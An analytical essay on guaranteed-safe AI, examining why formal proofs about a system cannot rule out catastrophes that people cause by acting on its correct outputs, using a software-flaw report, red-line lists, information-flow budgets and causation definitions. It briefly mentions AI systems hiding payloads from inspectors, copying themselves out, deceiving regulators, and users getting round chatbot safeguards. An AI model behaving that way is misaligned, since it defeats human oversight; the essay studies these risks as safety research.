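# Catastrophes caused by people acting on the outputs of provably safe AI

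## What guaranteed-safe AI promises, and the person who acts on its output

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, either a mathematical proof that it stays within stated limits or a proven upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of powerful AI to meet the kind of standard already required of the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants, and they doubt that testing alone is enough to meet it. They draw a parallel with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the same goal as "guaranteed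 safety by design".

A guarantee of this sort is about a system, but much of the damage that people fear from capable AI also requires a person who takes a correct design, program or explanation and decides to do harm with it. Harm that occurs only because a person chooses to act on an output is *human-mediated harm*. A system could satisfy every property set for its own behaviour and still give someone the means to cause a catastrophe, so it matters a great deal what the guarantee covers.

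### What a proof covers

The tools come from formal verification, a branch of computer science. An engineer writes a specification, which states in mathematical language what a program must do or must never do. A proof then establishes that the program meets the specification on every input the specification allows, and a small, trusted piece of software checks the proof line by line. Testing can't establish this, because a program that passes a million tests could still fail on the next input. For this reason, the developers of seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, claim that verification can establish the absence of bugs, while testing can only reveal their presence.

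A proof covers only what somebody wrote into it. The seL4 developers acknowledge that their confidentiality proof uses a hardware model that omits some of the ways secrets could leak, such as through the time an operation takes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the conclusion holds "only for the channels visible in the model". Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, adds that users may have expectations that none of the proved properties captures.

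*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes a programmer's test of a compression library that others had verified in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. Using automatically generated inputs, the programmer found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which the library runs. According to an extract on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million executions produced no memory errors in the application code, and the two bugs found were both outside what the proofs covered.

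The specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Lecture notes from MIT call this specification risk. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a stated proposition, but not that the proposition is the one the author meant. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a "provably correct" function named *inc* that subtracts one from its input. The function meets its specification because its declared type requires only that it take a whole number and return a whole number.

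The gap is wider for physical systems. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail through internal bugs, but nobody proved anything about the landing itself. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification would not reduce the other 80%.

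### World model, specification, verifier

Guaranteed-safe AI tries to move the boundary outward, from the software to its effects. It has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen in the world if a given output were released.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects or behaviours are acceptable.
- The *verifier* proves or bounds, relative to the world model, how far the system or its output meets the specification.

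Each component comes in weaker and stronger versions. A world model might be an opaque trained simulator, a causal model that human experts have audited, or, very ambitiously, a model proven to be a faithful abstraction of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want in any context, which nobody has. Dalrymple and colleagues set out eleven levels of verifier, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for a human to read. They count only the top three as giving strong guarantees.

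In Definition 3.1 of the paper, a guaranteed-safe AI system is one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a specification, a verifier and a world model, subject to three criteria. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier supplies a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should overapproximate them, meaning that it includes everything that could really happen and possibly some things that could not.

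That last criterion covers what a malicious reader does with an output only if it counts as a "relevant" future effect, which depends on the specification. If the specification constrains only the output itself (that a report be true, say, or a program free of certain bugs), then what a reader does next does not affect whether the system meets it, and the world model can leave readers out. The paper's example of translating code from one programming language to another works like this. Its specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of specified classes of vulnerability. Its world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do to it. Neither covers who later runs the translated program, or for what purpose. A specification about what happens in the world afterwards would need a different model.

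An appendix gives the formal version. Let S be the set of states of the world, A the set of actions open to the AI, and O the set of observations it can receive. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. The world model is a function

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)),

which takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state, so that it can express ignorance as well as chance. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the verifier's answer lies within a permissible range.

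This notation has no symbol for a person who receives an output. Releasing a report is one of the AI's actions. Whatever the reader then does is either included in how m maps one state of the world to the next or left out.

How well a guarantee about the model m holds in reality depends on how accurate m is. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to meet the specification over n steps should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is about 90%. The formula is fine, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate ε when one of the steps is a stranger's decision.

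Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptic who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, objects to the whole arrangement in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you've just moved it around a bit". The developer now has to convince everyone that the model matches the world. Ammann (2025), one of the paper's co-authors, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the match need not be exact. A model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without giving its exact value, and that limit may be all the proof needs. She adds that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. Both have a point, and they disagree less than it seems. Ammann now directs a programme on these lines at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she writes that as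 proving gets automated, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will have to audit carefully.

### Harm without a fault

The troublesome case has four steps:

1. An AI system meets its safety specification, and the proof is sound.
2. The system releases an output.
3. A person acts on the output.
4. Harm follows, and it would not have followed had the person chosen otherwise.

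Nothing in this sequence has to malfunction, since the output can be honest and correct, and its correctness can make matters worse. Anthropic, an AI developer, sorts systems into safety levels by how dangerous they are. Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the 2023 version, in which the risk from early systems seemed bounded partly because their dangerous information might be unreliable. Verification is a way of making information reliable for every reader.

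In the critical literature, Dickson comes closest to this case in a remark about chatbots and disinformation. He argues that the builders of a world model cannot know in advance how the recipient will use a given response. The recipient might put it in a political speech, post it on social media, or email it to someone on the other side of the world, and it is unclear whose mind the model would have to contain. Proponents concede much of this. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a robust formal ban on "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts outside the conversation. Ammann thinks the approach is unpromising for building safe chatbots and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. However, Tegmark and another co-author, Steve Omohundro, have claimed that proofs can eliminate misuse.

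Three other dangers resemble human-mediated harm but call for different remedies. The first is that the AI might hide a payload in its output, something harmful that the humans who inspect it cannot see. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI then has at most one bit of freedom, since it can only give the one right answer or decline to answer, which leaves no room for a hidden payload. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, the developer can instead cap the amount of information contained in the AI's choice among solutions. Neither defence addresses human-mediated harm, because a uniqueness proof would certify the one right answer even if people could use it to cause harm.

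Users can also trick a system into breaking its own rules. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its public release. A proof is a natural remedy, because a guarantee that holds for all inputs also holds for inputs designed to trick the system. But a proof can only guarantee that the system follows the rules that exist. In the four-step case, the user asks an ordinary question and gets an answer that the rules permit.

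An AI agent might also do the damage itself, for instance by copying itself out of its developer's computers and spreading like malware, a danger that Ammann wants guaranteed-safe AI to contain. The harm then comes from the system's own actions, which a specification for its behaviour is meant to constrain. The distinction between harm done by an AI and harm done by a person using its output is a little less clear when the output is a program, since a program also acts. If a person decides whether to run the program and against what, and it then does what its documentation describes, the harm still depends on that person's choice.

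### One report, two readers

Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in control software that many utilities use to run their plants. It writes a report that correctly describes the flaw, and a small program that tests whether an installation has it. The AI's developer has a proof that the program does what its documentation describes and nothing more. One utility reads the report, runs the test and repairs its systems. An intruder reads the same report and uses it to disable the systems of another utility that had not yet made the repair.

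The report is a *dual-use output*, meaning it serves both a legitimate purpose and a harmful one. Ammann observes that AI systems that help find and fix bugs are just as useful to someone who wants to exploit them. This scenario is plausible. According to a post on kirancodes.me, the cost of discovering security bugs is collapsing as AI agents improve, and most software now running was never built to withstand such scrutiny. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability of critical infrastructure to cyberattack may be one of the largest sources of catastrophic risk today.

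The proof about the test program does not show that the program is harmless everywhere. A commenter under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains that an engineer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, and perhaps that it behaves as intended under any attack. To prove that the program is no threat to anything else, the engineer would first have to encode every way the rest of the world might be harmed. The first utility can use the proof to confirm that the test is safe to run on its own plant, but the intruder can also use it to confirm that the test works.

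Suppressing the report would also have carried a risk. The flaw was there before the AI found it, and without the report, the first utility and everyone else who runs the software would have stayed exposed.

The specification required only that the report be true and that the program behave as documented. Both conditions held, so the verifier made no mistake. A stricter specification might have forbidden the release, but that would have left the first utility worse off. A larger world model might have included the intruder, if its builders had known what to assume about him. It is unclear which component, if any, should have stopped this.

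## Properties of outputs, of outcomes and of whole histories

A developer who dislikes the result can always write a stricter specification, but how much that achieves depends on which facts the specification refers to. Whether an *output-level property* holds depends only on what goes into the system and what comes out. An example is that a translated program does the same thing as the original. Whether an *outcome-level property* holds depends on what later happens in the world, such as whether anyone gets hurt.

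Dalrymple and colleagues make this distinction when they explain why guaranteed-safe AI needs a world model. Without one, they write, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, while people often care about the relation between inputs and *outcomes*. In their example, to check that an AI system never takes an action that leads to a human being harmed, the verifier needs a model of whether a given action is likely to lead to harm in a given context. They would also like specifications to refer to things that nobody observes directly, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome.

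A few properties fall between the two. The same paper suggests that a specification for automated medical research could limit the toxicity of the molecules it identifies. A verifier cannot determine toxicity from the text of an output, even with a perfect model of physics, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. It therefore needs a world model, but one that contains only biology, since a molecule is equally toxic in the hands of a pharmacist and a poisoner. For human-mediated harm, then, it matters both whether the verifier has a world model and whether the property can differ between recipients.

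### The chatbot that must never give harmful advice

Dalrymple and colleagues consider two ways to specify that a chatbot must never give "harmful" advice. The first defines harm by its consequences, which requires a very detailed world model. The second requires the chatbot never to give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. The verifier then doesn't have to predict what the advice will do, because the specification concerns only the system's beliefs. But it needs a reliable way to extract those beliefs, which is difficult when the system is a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues add that "harm" is vague under either definition, and that people will disagree about whether someone in an edge case has been harmed.

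If researchers could extract a chatbot's beliefs perfectly, the second rule would block advice that the chatbot expects to do harm, which would be useful. But the chatbot's "beliefs" about a user can come only from its training and from what the user has typed. If an honest engineer and an intruder type the same words, the chatbot has the same evidence about both, so the rule can't distinguish between them.

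Developers could also replace harm with a proxy that is easier to define and measure. Dalrymple and colleagues rightly warn that a proxy may track people's judgements well in normal situations but stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it. Honest, correct outputs pose a problem even without such optimisation, because a perfect measurement of the output doesn't measure what happens when people act on it.

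### Two worlds with the same request

A short proof shows how general the difficulty is. Let *x* be the request, *y* the output, and *w* everything else about the world, including who receives *y* and what they intend. Let H(*x*, *y*, *w*) equal 1 if releasing *y* in world *w* leads a person to do harm with it, and 0 otherwise. An output-level rule R takes *x* and *y* and returns "permit" or "forbid".

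1. Take two possible worlds, *w*₁ and *w*₂, in which the system receives the same request *x* and produces the same output *y*.
2. In *w*₁ the recipient is benign and puts *y* to good use, so H(*x*, *y*, *w*₁) = 0. In *w*₂ the recipient is malicious and does harm with it, so H(*x*, *y*, *w*₂) = 1.
3. R depends only on *x* and *y*, which are the same in both worlds. Its verdict is therefore the same in both.
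4. If the verdict is "permit", the system releases *y* in *w*₂ and harm follows.
5. If the verdict is "forbid", the system withholds *y* in *w*₁ and the benefit is lost.

So R makes a mistake in one world or the other, however sophisticated it is. Whether R is a list of banned words or a superintelligent judge of text, it returns the same verdict in both worlds, even though they require different verdicts.

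Call a rule *sound* if it never permits an output that leads to harm, and *exact* if it forbids those outputs and no others. If there is even one dual-use output of the kind in step 2, no output-level rule is exact. Sound output-level rules still exist, such as the rule that forbids every output. The most permissive sound rule permits *y* exactly when H(*x*, *y*, *w*) = 0 in every world *w* that might be the real one. Any rule that permits more allows harm in some possible world.

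Randomizing the output doesn't help either. If the system releases *y* with probability *p* whenever it receives *x*, it assists the malicious recipient with probability *p* and refuses the benign one with probability 1 − *p*. A developer can choose *p* to make one error less likely, but the two error rates always add up to 1.

A rule that depends on the request can catch an intruder who carelessly gives himself away, but a careful one can write what an engineer would write. A rule could do better if it also depended on something he can't choose as freely as his words, such as a verified identity, but then it would no longer be a rule about requests and outputs alone.

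### What the best sound rule would forbid

In the running example, *x* is a request to look for flaws in the control software, and *y* is the report and the test program. The benign recipient is the utility that repairs its systems, and the malicious one is the intruder. The best sound rule forbids the report because an intruder gets it in some possible world.

That verdict depends on H counting only harm that someone does with the output, which makes withholding the report harmless by definition. If the developer counts damage to the utilities from any cause, forbidding the report isn't sound either, because the flaw remains unrepaired.

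Output-level properties can still reduce the danger. The specification could require that the test program only read information from an installation, and a verifier could prove this for every input. The intruder then couldn't disable a plant with the program itself, but he would still learn from it which plants had the flaw, and he would still have the report.

Sound but overcautious rules are accepted in the literature. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" specifications, which aim to be sufficient for safety without being necessary. The top level of their scale of world models uses no model at all and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. This requirement doesn't make an output-level property any stricter, because whether the property holds depends only on the request and the output. But a ban on human-mediated harm becomes much stricter, since it has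 to hold even in a world where every reader is as malicious and capable as a reader could be.

A sound rule also prevents the good uses of whatever it forbids. Little is lost when an output has almost no good uses, and few people would object to a system that refuses to design a nuclear weapon. When the good uses are common and important, the loss can be very large. The same paper gives the example of an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and similar molecules. The system's specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept sequences with the potential to benefit human health. A sequence that is useful for both vaccine research and a weapon fits both descriptions. The system is supposed to check that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. But the example's world model covers only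 the relationship between molecular structure and disease, so the bound would have to assume something about the customers.

Safety engineers have met this difficulty in other products. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast traditional engineering, which assesses a product in the setting where people will use it, with the assessment of general-purpose AI models, which focuses mostly on capabilities. On the traditional view, nobody can assess a product's benefit or risk without knowing the context in which it will be used. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home might handle frail people, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the most important control for the same robot might be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

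One standard in the car industry introduces the idea of analysing a component "out of context". McDermid and colleagues say that in their experience this is difficult, because the analysis has to cover every possible use. Their example is an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle, in various combinations. Covering all of these was more complex than analysing one actual design. A correct explanation of how a control system fails has far more uses than a motor does, and a sound analysis of it would have to cover the worst ones.

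Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers may be unable to define formally what it means for a self-driving car to classify every object correctly, but they can define what it means for the car not to hit anything. Similarly, "no utility loses control of its plant" may be easier to write down than "this report is harmless". That seems true, and is a good reason to prefer outcome-level specifications, but they can still be hard to prove. Engineers build the car's sensors, brakes and steering, whereas a proof that the utility stays safe would also have to cover the intruder, who is not part of anything they build.

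### Short lists of forbidden things

Many researchers have given up on defining "safe" and list forbidden things instead. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give a very short list for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. They think a developer who needs certainty that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" must impose those requirements and run only versions that provably obey them.

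The bans on lying and escaping concern the system's own conduct. They aren't easy to formalise, and a ban on escape requires a model of the computers around the system, but whether the system has lied or escaped doesn't depend on what a user later decides. The ban on inventing bioweapons is different because whether a design is a weapon depends on what somebody could do with it. A developer might make this ban output-level by listing particular pathogens, but then the proof covers only the list. If the ban instead covers anything that a capable person could turn into a weapon, the two-worlds argument applies and the system has to refuse some legitimate biology.

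Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proofs can eliminate misuse because no malicious user can coax an AGI into doing something harmful that it provably cannot do. This holds only for harms that someone has already written into the specification. For a bioterrorism scenario, they propose that an AI for biochemical design should release only designs that are "provably safe for humans". This could work as a sound rule, but many medicines would presumably fail it because they are dangerous at the wrong dose.

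Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has several times proposed lists of this kind, whose items he calls "red lines". Gu (2025), in *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, reports him explaining that general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for anyone to "easily write down what it means to be safe". But you can write down some things you definitely don't want.

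In his earlier *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) to a US Senate forum, Russell asked for proofs that systems will not copy themselves or break into other computers, divulge classified information, or defame real people. He offered these as examples and called such conditions necessary but not sufficient for safety. They all concern the system's conduct. The same statement lists biosecurity first in its summary of newly emerging risks, because AI systems can generate or spread knowledge about toxins and disease organisms. Yet none of these conditions would stop a system from explaining that knowledge to a stranger.

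In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories included Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. A year later, Russell and eight colleagues published a longer list in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They distinguished unacceptable *uses* of AI by people from unacceptable *behaviours*, which an AI system must not engage in even when a person asks. They meant their list to cover only behaviours.

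The following table sorts the entries in all four lists by whether they concern what the system does or what other people become able to do.

| List | What the system itself does | What other people become able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | lying; escaping | inventing bioweapons |
| Russell | self-replication and breaking into computers; divulging classified information; defamation | none |
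| IDAIS | copying or improving itself; seeking power; carrying out cyberattacks; deceiving its designers or regulators | assisting the development of weapons of mass destruction |
| World Economic Forum | self-replication; breaking into computers; physical attacks; impersonating a human; defamation; surveillance; disclosing private information; discrimination | advising on weapons of mass destruction |

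Of the 20 entries, 17 concern the system's conduct. The other three concern weapons of mass destruction and are the hardest to state precisely. IDAIS says that no AI system should "substantially increase" the ability of actors to design such weapons. This limits *uplift*, which is how much the output increases a person's chance of achieving a harmful result. The same explanation might give a novice a great deal of uplift and an expert none, so nobody can measure uplift from the output alone.

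Russell and his colleagues want red lines to be clear, obviously justified, and universal, meaning that they apply consistently across contexts. In the World Economic Forum piece, they acknowledge that advising on weapons of mass destruction is difficult to define clearly, because what counts as effective advice depends on "the intent and background knowledge of the user". Intent is what differs between *w*₁ and *w*₂. Dual-use outputs will also make the universality condition hard to satisfy, since the right verdict on them changes with the context.

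The running example would cross almost none of these lines. The report is true, the AI did not copy itself or attack anyone, and no weapon of mass destruction is involved. The cyberattack line in the IDAIS statement applies to attacks an AI system carries out autonomously, but a person carried out this one.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on an expert meeting in Athens, gives a more recent and broader list of seven domains, including loss of control, chemical and biological threats, autonomous control of critical infrastructure, and "cyber-offensive capabilities". The last would probably cover the flaw report, but it might equally cover the tool that the first utility used to protect itself.

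The short lists are still useful. A proof that an AI never breaks into computers would be a great achievement, but it would not reduce the harm people cause by acting on the AI's outputs.

### Rules about a single history

The discussion so far has assumed one request and one output, but people ask follow-up questions. A system could give a hundred answers that its specification permits individually but would forbid if they were combined into one. To rule this out, a specification has to cover the whole history of requests and outputs.

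In computer science, a *trace* is the sequence of states that a system passes through in one run, written t = s₀s₁s₂…. A *trace property* P is a set of traces, namely the acceptable ones. If T is the set of all traces that a system can produce, the system satisfies P when every one of them is acceptable, or T ⊆ P.

A *safety property* requires that some "bad thing" doesn't happen during a run (Alpern and Schneider, 1986, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*). A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting a reply. No finite record can show that this requirement was violated, because the reply might still come. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important requirements on an AI system's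 behaviour, so their "safety specification" need not be a safety property.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a system that may read files and write to the network, but may not write to the network after reading a file. A monitor can enforce this with very little memory by recording the first file read and blocking any later network write. Another of their examples is access control, which requires every operation to be consistent with the requester's rights.

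Rules about accumulated answers can take the same form. Suppose one answer describes the flaw in the control software, and the answer to another question lists the utilities that run that software. Each answer might be harmless alone. A specification could prohibit giving both to the same user. This is a safety property of the system's record of that user, and a monitor can check it by looking up the earlier answers before it releases the next one.

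Suppose an office's statistical database lets analysts ask for the total salary of any group of at least five employees, but never for one person's salary. An analyst asks for the total for a department of ten, and then for the total for the nine who are not its director. The rule allows both questions, but subtracting the second total from the first gives the director's salary. If the office keeps a record of past questions, it can refuse the second one, but it would then also refuse an honest analyst who needed both totals for a budget.

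US rules on classified information apply a similar idea. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association that itself merits classification and that no single item reveals. This complicates Russell's red line about classified information. Officials have already decided what a hostile reader could do with each classified item and labelled it accordingly, which seems to make a ban on divulging those items easy to check. But nobody has labelled the combinations that an AI system might assemble for the first time.

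### Rules that compare histories

Some important requirements can be checked only by comparing different possible runs of a system. The usual example is *noninterference*, a confidentiality rule under which commands from users with high clearance must have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Suppose a low-clearance user sees the system print a 0. The system has leaked information if it would have printed a 1 had the high-clearance user done something else, but not if it would have printed a 0 regardless. Deciding which is the case requires comparing this run with one that didn't take place.

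Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a *hyperproperty*. A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. They treat a system as the set of traces it can produce, so a hyperproperty specifies which systems are acceptable. Their version of noninterference requires that for every trace t the system can produce, it can also produce a trace t′ with no high-clearance inputs and the same events visible to low-clearance users. Every information-flow policy they investigated was a hyperproperty and not a trace property.

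A requirement that the mean response time over all runs stay below one second is also a hyperproperty, because one slow run doesn't violate it if the others are fast enough. A guarantee that at most one conversation in a million leads to harm would be one too, because no single conversation could show that it was false.

A hyperproperty can also be lost when engineers turn a loose design into a working program, which narrows down the behaviours the design left open. A trace property survives this narrowing, because if every behaviour of the design was acceptable, every behaviour of the program is too. Clarkson and Schneider give an example of a hyperproperty that doesn't survive. Their design may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. A program that always outputs the secret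 bit is a legitimate narrowing of this design, but it reveals the secret.

Guaranteed-safe AI can include such requirements, since Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow hyperproperties in a safety specification, but verifying them is harder. For some hyperproperties, a fixed number of runs is enough to demonstrate any violation, so engineers can use an ordinary proof about that many copies of the system running side by side. Clarkson and Schneider did not have complete verification methods for the general case.

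### How permissible answers add up

Noninterference is too strict for a system meant to provide information, because a useful answer about the control software has to depend on facts about that software. A developer might instead allow some dependence but limit how much each answer reveals. The field that measures this is called quantitative information flow.

Suppose the secret is a 20-digit binary number, with all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities equally likely. A rule permits an answer only if it reveals at most 2 bits, which here means the answer can take at most four values. A user asks for the first two digits, then the next two, and so on. Every answer satisfies the rule, and after ten answers the user has the whole number.

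After *k* such answers, the user could have seen at most 4ᵏ different sequences of replies, so their best guess at the secret is right with probability at most 4ᵏ/2²⁰. That limit is 1 in 1,024 after five answers and still only 1 in 16 after eight, so someone monitoring the user's chances would see little to worry about for most of the sequence. The limit then rises to 1 in 4 after nine answers, and after ten the user can be certain.

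The obvious remedy is to limit the number of answers each user can get. If the system stops after five answers, the user has at most 10 of the 20 bits. This limit applies to one user's history, so it is a safety property, and the system can enforce it with a counter. The right limit depends on what the user already knows, because someone who got half of the bits elsewhere needs only five answers to get the rest. Users' background knowledge therefore makes the limit hard to set, just as it made advice on weapons hard to define.

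A budget measured in bits is also hard to apply to dangerous knowledge, because bits measure the quantity of information and not its importance. A yes-or-no answer about whether a design would work carries at most one bit, but it might help a malicious person more than a long textbook chapter. To set a meaningful budget, a developer would have to weight answers by how much they help someone do harm, which is again a property of outcomes.

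### Several users and several suppliers

A budget for each user assumes that users don't share what they learn. If two people each get five answers from the system and share them, they have all 20 bits, although neither has exceeded the limit. The supplier has records of both histories and could in principle count them together, but it would have to know which users were cooperating, and its records may not show that.

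A supplier could apply the limit of five answers to all users combined, but then whoever asked the sixth new question, who might well be an engineer at a utility, would get no answer. It would be better to fix in advance a set of answers that stays harmless even if one person holds all of them, and to give everybody answers only from that set. Users would then gain nothing by cooperating. People whose legitimate questions need answers outside the set would be refused, as happens under any sound rule.

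Even this works only while there is one supplier. Suppose two companies each adopt such a set, and each set covers a different half of the secret. Both companies can prove that they satisfy their specifications, but a user who consults both can obtain the whole secret.

The missing requirement can be stated mathematically. Clarkson and Schneider point out that a policy on several systems can be expressed as a hyperproperty of one larger system, the product of them all, whose traces record what every component does at each step. But this product would have to include every AI supplier, every library, and every copy of a model that someone runs on a private computer. No company controls all of that or could prove anything about it. A company could prove its own part by assuming that the others release no more than a stated amount, but the guarantee would depend on that assumption being true.

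The two-worlds argument applies here with a history in place of a single output. Suppose a user has received four answers from the first company, which give him the first eight digits, and now asks for the next two. In one world he has no other digits, and in the other he has already obtained the last ten from the second company. The first company's records are identical in both worlds, so a rule that depends only on those records either lets him complete the secret when he has the last ten digits or blocks a harmless request when he doesn't.

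## Whether a system causes the harm that a person chooses to do

A developer could require that the system never cause harm, instead of trying to describe dangerous outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues think this rule could become a formal specification if someone supplied formal definitions of harm and causation. Both are hard to define, but philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of each, and an appendix to the paper sketches one pair. These definitions mostly give the same result when a machine injures someone directly. Their results differ when another person acts between the machine's output and the injury, especially if that person could have caused the injury without the machine.

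### Three intruders

In the running example, an AI system's correct report on a software flaw lets one utility repair its plant and lets an intruder shut down another. Nothing in the story settles what the intruder would have done without the report. Here are three possibilities:

- In the *no-alternative case*, he could not have found the flaw himself, and nobody else would have told him about it.
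- In the *week-later case*, he would have found it himself a week later.
- In the *second-supplier case*, he would have got the same report at once from another company's AI system.

The report, the intruder's intentions and the damage are the same in each case. Suppose a successful attack shuts a plant down for the rest of the year, and let the value of an outcome be the fraction of the coming year that the plant runs. The value is 0 if the attack comes now, about 0.02 if it comes a week later, and 1 if it never comes.

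### The but-for test

The simplest test of causation, which courts use, is that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. In the no-alternative case, the release of the report is a cause, because without it the plant would still be running. In the second-supplier case it isn't, because the intruder would have had the same report anyway. In the week-later case, the answer depends on how an engineer describes the damage. The release is a cause of the plant going down this week, but not of it going down this year, which would have happened anyway.

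Dalrymple and colleagues use this test in the appendix to their paper, though they note that the full definition of causation is somewhat more complicated. A verifier that relied on the test would permit releasing the report whenever the world model showed that the intruder could get it just as quickly elsewhere. That seems sensible for facts already in every library.

The test works badly between competitors. Suppose two companies both apply it, and each can predict what the other will do. If one releases the report, a second release makes no difference, so the test permits the other to release it too. If one withholds the report, a release by the other would enable the intruder to shut down the plant, so the test forbids it. The test therefore allows both companies to withhold the report, but it also allows both to release it. If both release it, the intruder shuts down the plant using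 a report that each company has proved harmless.

### Actual causation

The but-for test also gives answers that almost everyone rejects. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Under the but-for test, Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break, yet it seems obvious that it did. Philosophers call this *preemption*.

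Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation*, meaning the causation of one particular event by another, that handles such cases. It starts with a causal model M. The model consists of variables and equations that determine the value of each variable from the values of others. Factors outside the model, called the context u, determine where everything starts. In Halpern's 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of an event φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

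- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happen.
- AC2: There is a set of variables W such that if we hold W at its actual values and change X to some other value x′, φ does not happen.
- AC3: X is minimal, so the cause contains no irrelevant parts.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that we may hold some facts fixed as they actually were. In the bottle example, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause.

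The second-supplier case has the same structure. Let R = 1 if the first system releases the report, S = 1 if the second system supplies it, and D = 1 if the plant goes down. The intruder turns to the second system only if the first one refuses, so

S = 1 − R and D = max(R, S).

The actual values are R = 1, S = 0 and D = 1. If we change R to 0, S becomes 1 and the plant still goes down, so the release fails the but-for test. But if we hold S at its actual value of 0 and change R to 0, D becomes 0, so the release is an actual cause.

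The same reasoning applies to the week-later case, with a later attack in place of the second supplier. It no longer matters whether the engineer specifies when the damage occurs. The release is also an actual cause in the no-alternative case, since Halpern proves that every but-for cause meets his definition. A verifier using that definition would therefore count the release as a cause in all three intruders' cases.

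However, this agreement depends on which variables the engineer includes. Suppose she leaves out S and includes only a variable for whether the intruder has the report, which equals 1 whichever company supplies it. Then she has no useful variable to freeze, and the release isn't a cause. Halpern's railway example has the same difficulty. Flipping a switch sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks meet again and the train arrives either way. The flip counts as a cause of the arrival if the model has separate variables for whether the train went left and whether it went right, but not if it has one variable for which track the train takes.

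Halpern responds that some contrasts are too abnormal to count. To count the flip as a cause, we have to imagine a train that doesn't go left even though the switch points left. By the same reasoning, one could dismiss the contrast in the second-supplier case, where the intruder asks the second system for the report and doesn't get it. But Suzy's case also requires a slightly odd world, in which Billy throws accurately and his rock doesn't hit an intact bottle. Deciding which worlds are too odd to count seems to require judgement, and it is hard to see how a verifier could do it.

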